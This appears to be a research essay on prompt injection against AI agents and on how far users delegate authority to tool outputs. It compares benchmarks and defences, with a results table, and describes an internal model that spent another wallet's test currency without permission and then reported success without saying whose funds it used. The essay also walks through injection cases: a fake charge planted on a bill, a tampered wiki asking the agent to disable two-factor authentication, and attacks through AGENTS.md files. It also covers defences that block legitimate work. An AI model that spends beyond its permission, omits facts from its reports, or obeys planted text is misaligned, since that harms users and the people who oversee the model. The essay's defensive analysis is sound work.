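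Researchers would plot the share of tasks in which at least one attack had succeeded after a given number of tries. They would then plot the same curve for the same models with an outside check, and record how many legitimate tasks the models completed with and without it. If the first curve stayed close to zero after hundreds of tries, the outside check would add little protection to justify its drawbacks. If the first curve kept climbing while the second stayed flat, better training would only be increasing the number of tries attackers need.

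## How much can a user leave to a tool output?

Users often leave unclear which instructions they have authorized, so even a model that never obeyed an unauthorized instruction would have to work out which ones were authorized. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "pay my latest electricity bill". The agent has to read the bill to learn the amount and the account. But if it could use the bill to fill in anything the user had left out, a note on the bill asking for a second payment as a service charge would also count as an instruction to follow.

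Researchers disagree about how much of a decision a user can leave to a tool output. Agents must let tool outputs settle some details to do ordinary work, such as paying a bill when a user asks. But if the rules for this are too loose, strangers could gain authority over an agent's actions just by writing that they have it.

### From a bank lookup to a company's veto

The transfer to Alice leaves very little to the tool output. The user has chosen the payee and the amount, and Alice's account number was fixed before the agent looked it up, so a different number from the banking tool would be an error.

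A user who asks an agent to choose among options leaves more undecided. If the user asks for a quiet hotel in Paris for under $200, the agent may rely on search results for which hotels have rooms and what they cost. The user still sets the standards for choosing, so a line in a listing that tells agents to rank that hotel first has no authority. Sometimes the agent has to infer the standards. Infobae describes an example from OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec in which the model compares job offers. The model may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

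A user who says "Pay the bill in this file" has decided that the agent should make one payment, for this bill, and the file may determine who gets the money and how much. Li and colleagues discuss a narrower version in which the user states the amount and leaves only the recipient to the file. If a message from somewhere else supplies a different account, the tool and the amount are still right, so the agent has to notice that the account didn't come from the file the user named.

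A user who tells an agent to do what Alice asked in her email has decided whose wishes to follow, but not even what kind of action to take. As Weng and colleagues point out, an agent that treats the email purely as data has no action to take. The user presumably had a range of favours in mind, which probably included sending Alice the meeting notes and excluded sending her the user's passwords. But the user never stated that limit, so the agent has to guess it.

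A coding agent may find instructions in a source the user never mentioned. Many code repositories contain a file of instructions for agents working on the project, often called AGENTS.md, which might list the tests to run before finishing. A user who asks for a new feature has decided what to build, and the agent may follow the file on how to build it. But the user may never have read the file, and anyone who can edit it can influence every agent that later works in the repository. The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through a file of this kind.

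A company might also require its agent to submit each payment to a permission checker and to stop if the checker refuses. The refusal is a tool output, but the agent should obey it even if the user objects, because the company outranks the user here and has given the checker a veto. An approval only removes the company's objection and doesn't show that the user wants the payment. Similarly, AIRGuard lets a step's permission be narrower than the task's but never broader. The agent must get the answer directly from the checker, since anyone can write an email that quotes an approval.

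The checker can stop any payment but can't start one, while Alice's email can start almost any reasonable action. How much authority a user or company delegates therefore depends on both the kind of decision and how many details they leave open.

### OpenAI's rule on delegation

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI lets people delegate authority to tool outputs and quoted text, but only authority they have, so a user can't overrule the developer by telling the model to follow a web page's instructions.

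A delegation can be narrow. For example, a developer gives a customer service model a quoted block of a customer's preferences and tells it to use them for style but not substance. The preferences include a thank-you phrase to end every reply and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the model should refuse and add the thank-you phrase. OpenAI counts both giving the discount and leaving out the phrase as mistakes, so a model that avoided manipulation by ignoring the whole block would still respond incorrectly.

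Users can also delegate implicitly, for example by asking for a new feature in a repository that contains an AGENTS.md file. OpenAI tells the model to follow instructions that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and to ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task. If the user might have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and point out the assumption prominently in its answer.

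The model should judge what the user intended by considering where the text came from and how much the user probably knew about it. An AGENTS.md file in the agent's working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

This guidance is less clear about high-risk instructions that the user plainly intended the agent to follow, such as a large payment in a bill the user asked the agent to pay. Under a literal reading, the agent would pay and mention its assumptions afterwards. OpenAI's separate rules on side effects call for more caution. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the general aim as having the model fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its real-world actions.

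IH-Benchmark (McCauley et al.) draws a similar line. Its tool outputs supply information for the user's task but are not "independently authorized to issue new instructions". For example, an email that the agent has to summarize is information, but a line in it dictating the summary's language is an instruction. The word "independently" implies that a user could grant this authority, but the benchmark doesn't test that. Its harmless tests contain no planted instructions, so a model that ignored every instruction in every tool output could get a perfect score on the whole tool portion, even though it would fail OpenAI's thank-you example.

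### When the text claims to have authority

Planted text can also claim that the user or an employer has already approved something. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test with pairs of professional-looking emails that differed in only one clause. In some cases the user's request allowed the agent only to read, and in others it allowed the agent to act. In the read-only cases, some emails claimed an authorization that the user had never given.

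Software trained to detect planted instructions did little better than chance at telling the paired emails apart. An email's wording alone can't establish whether the agent may act, because that depends on what the user delegated. Training didn't reliably help either. SecAlign, which trains models to prefer the user's instructions over planted ones, made the agent send messages more often when the user had allowed it only to read.

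Weng and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that looks for support outside the claim itself. In their example, a bill justifies a demand with the phrase "per compliance policy". ARGUS checks whether the agent, as part of the user's task, had already consulted an authoritative policy that supports the demand. If it hadn't, the agent can still read the phrase but can't rely on it to justify a payment.

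A false claim is harder to reject when the user has delegated authority to its source. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow new security instructions on the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now also tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The agent should stop and ask. Clubic reports that the example is still in the October 2026 version.

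The user meant to delegate to the IT department, and the page was only a way to find out what the department wanted. The agent can't see who wrote each line, so it has to notice that these are strange requests for an IT department. It would probably miss a change that looked routine.

### Steps that nobody listed in advance

Some legitimate steps become apparent only after the agent starts work. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to answer an email and attach a named file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files to find the right one, but a plan written beforehand might not include a search. The user has already chosen the file and the recipient, and the agent can use the search results to locate the file. ToolFence's review of missing permissions is meant for steps like this.

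In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to fetch it from the mailbox and enter it on a confirmation page. The agent can't log in without following these outside instructions, so rather than discard them all, Li and colleagues compare each step with permissions derived from the user's request. They offer these workflows as illustrations and don't report how often ToolFence handles them correctly.

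The website may set its own login procedure because the user chose to log in there. Its authority doesn't extend to anything else the agent does in the mailbox, and an instruction to enter the code on another site would fall outside the user's request.

In a contrasting example from OpenAI, a user gives an agent their income and Social Security number and asks about a tax credit. A web page recommends an instant check that involves putting both numbers in a web address. The agent should keep looking, since it can answer the question without sending private data to a site the user didn't choose.

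Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes an incident in June, when an internal OpenAI model was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model was free to devise its own method but had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any it found. It searched 362 addresses and spent test currency, which had no real value, from one of them.

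In its reasoning log, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that using the money was acceptable because the phrase that unlocked the wallet was public and the money was worthless. It then reported that it had finished the task but didn't mention whose funds it had used. The search had correctly located the money, but that didn't give the model permission to spend it.

OpenAI's new Model Spec contains a similar case, reported by Clubic, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says that only bereaved passengers qualify. The model may not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay. OpenAI doesn't read "by any means" as permission to lie, even though the model has learned from the airline which lie would work.

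### A new bank account and an old allergy

The supplier example in the October 2026 text shows that a delegation can have limits the user never stated. Each regular invoice may set the amount to be paid, up to $5,000, but the agent must stop if the supplier's bank details change, even though the user didn't mention them. Clubic notes that criminals who impersonate suppliers often begin by asking for such a change.

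Ordinary software could catch this by comparing the account with last month's, without interpreting any text. It would also flag genuine changes. That is acceptable because suppliers rarely change banks and the user can check by phoning a number already on file.

In the pad thai example, the old order email that mentions the user's peanut allergy doesn't affect who gets paid. It gives the agent a reason to ask about adding a note, but doesn't settle what the agent should tell the new restaurant. As quoted by thezvi, OpenAI objects to adding the note silently because that doesn't respect "contextual integrity", the idea that information people share in one setting shouldn't automatically pass to another. Users can override this default by telling the agent to add such notes without asking, or to leave them out.

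Thezvi complains that in many of the new examples, several reasons support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance for difficult cases. That seems fair for the supplier example, since almost any sensible bookkeeper would question a new bank account. A better test would be an invoice for $4,900 from a supplier that usually charges $900. The invoice is under the limit and the payment goes to the right account, but the user may not have meant to approve it.

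### What benchmark users leave out

A benchmark can measure excessive caution only if some of its user requests leave the agent something to find in tool outputs. Weng and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks mostly lack such requests, because requests such as "send $500" to a stated account already include everything the agent needs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), an earlier survey, makes the same criticism and finds that defences struggle to distinguish legitimate reliance on context from manipulation.

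Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, make the opposite complaint that every request in AgentDojo and AgentDyn leaves the sensitive values entirely to untrusted text, as in a request to read payments.txt and pay the bill. They expect real users to specify at least one such value themselves, for example by giving the account number and leaving only the amount to the file.

Both papers discuss AgentDojo, and their descriptions can't both be right about it. Costa and colleagues had found that the correct steps in many of its banking tasks depended on tool outputs, so Weng and colleagues' description is too sweeping. The papers may disagree partly because letting a tool output determine a step is different from letting it supply a value.

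To correct the problem, Weng and colleagues had four heavy users of agents write 40 tasks that deliberately left out details, while Sequeira and Iqbal had a language model write 757 tasks, including some with more details filled in. Neither set came from records of what people ask agents to do, so neither shows how much users normally delegate.

### Legitimate work that defences refuse

Weng and colleagues tested several defences on their tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. ToolFilter allows only tools that the user's request seems to need. InjecGuard is a classifier that looks for planted instructions. MELON, described earlier, reruns the agent without the user's request. The researchers also tried telling the agent to treat outside text as data.

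ARGUS first derives three limits from the user's request, such as the type and scope of the task, and leaves the missing details open. When the agent proposes an action that changes something, ARGUS checks that trustworthy passages support the values in it. It also checks that the action stays within the limits, because a bill might support every value in a payment that the user never requested.

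| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a blocked action | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | – | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Told to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | – | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

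MELON stopped the most attacks but blocked an action in more than a third of the tasks that contained no attack. ARGUS did nearly as well against attacks with far fewer mistaken blocks. Only 40 tasks contained no attack, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the mistaken-block rate, and small differences mean little. A blocked action doesn't always ruin the task, since the agent can try again.

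The last column shows that even with ARGUS, the agent completed only about a third of the tasks under attack, slightly fewer than without any defence. ARGUS usually kept the agent from doing what the attacker wanted, but most of the time the user still didn't get the bill paid or the message sent. When the attacks' writers revised them with full knowledge of ARGUS, the attacks' success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. The largest rise, from 2.5% to 15.0%, was for instructions passed from one agent to another.

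Agent-Sentry learns what legitimate work usually looks like from records of earlier runs. It sends a small share of unclear actions to a language model, which compares them with the user's request. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests on their own benchmark, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of legitimate runs. It blocked legitimate runs more often for the shopping and GitHub agents (6% to 8%) than for the other five (3% or less). Those two agents often need values from product listings or software issues that strangers wrote, and the user's request gives the system little to check those values against.

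Stricter systems can do much worse on open-ended work. Sequeira and Iqbal cite an AgentDyn result in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks. Tool outputs in AgentDyn often contain legitimate instructions.

### Limits on what a user delegates

One proposal is for users to name the source in advance. If the user has named the bill file, the agent should not use an account number from an unrelated email. This doesn't help when someone has altered the file. Agent-Sentry's language model would look for a passage telling the agent to use a different account, since bills don't normally contain such instructions. But Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that a fake invoice could get through if it looks just like a real one.

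A user is better protected against a fake invoice if they let the file fill in only one field. If the user supplies the account and the file supplies the amount, a forged bill can cause an overpayment but can't send the money to someone else. This adds little work for regular bills, because software can remember the account. For a first bill, the user would have to find and check the account number, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

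Users can also limit what they delegate to one task. OpenAI proposes that a user and an agent agree on a scope before longer jobs, including which tools the agent may use, a spending limit and a time limit. For a business trip to London, the agent suggests limits of $4,000 and 24 hours and asks the user to confirm. Any agents that help with the job must stay within the same scope. Hotel listings can then influence the booking without raising the budget, but they can still lead the agent to make a bad booking for $3,900.

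The remaining proposal is to ask the user whenever a tool output would change who receives money, data or access. This would cover the supplier's new account and the outside administrators on the wiki. It would interrupt people much less often than asking them to approve every action, but it works only if the agent or the software notices the change.

Products already rely on users to confirm purchases. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November. Agents can gather items to buy, but the user must approve each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The scan is good evidence that the account holder approved the purchase, but not that they looked closely at what they were buying or from whom.

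Approval rates don't show how well people judge these requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the great majority of permission prompts, which would be fine if all the actions they approved were acceptable. To assess their judgment, we would need to know how many bad requests they reject, which IntentFlow's test didn't measure either.

There are still reasons to make confirmations rare and specific. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. The prompts in Choi and colleagues' tests also repeated the agent's mistaken reasoning, so even an attentive user had little information to help them spot the mistake. A prompt about the supplier could instead show the old account number, taken directly from the payment records, beside the new one, taken directly from the invoice, with a note that the account has changed. That would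 give the user a reason to phone the supplier before approving.

### Evidence that would place the line

Records of real requests would show whether people usually name the payee, as Sequeira and Iqbal expect, or let a file supply the name, as in many of AgentDojo's banking tasks. With users' consent, researchers could sample these records and ask the users which of the agent's choices they had meant to leave open. The answers would probably differ between paying bills and writing code, and the limits on what users can leave to a tool output should differ too.

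Researchers could test agents by keeping a tool output fixed and changing only the user's request. In one case, the user would ask the agent to follow a manual, email or repository file, and in the other, only to summarize it. The agent would pass if it acted on the instructions in the first case but not in the second. The test of paired emails already varies the user's permission this way, but researchers would need to extend it to payments, logins and instruction files, and count refusals of permitted work as carefully as successful attacks.

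A study of confirmation prompts would have people use an agent for their own work over several weeks, while researchers occasionally inserted a harmful change into a simulated payment or sharing request. Some participants would see a prompt for every action, and others only when the recipient changed. If the second group caught nearly all the harmful changes, users could safely leave a good deal to tool outputs and rely on a prompt when the recipient changes. If that group approved most of the harmful changes, software would have to keep recipients fixed until someone had verified a change by another route, and users would have to accept the delay.
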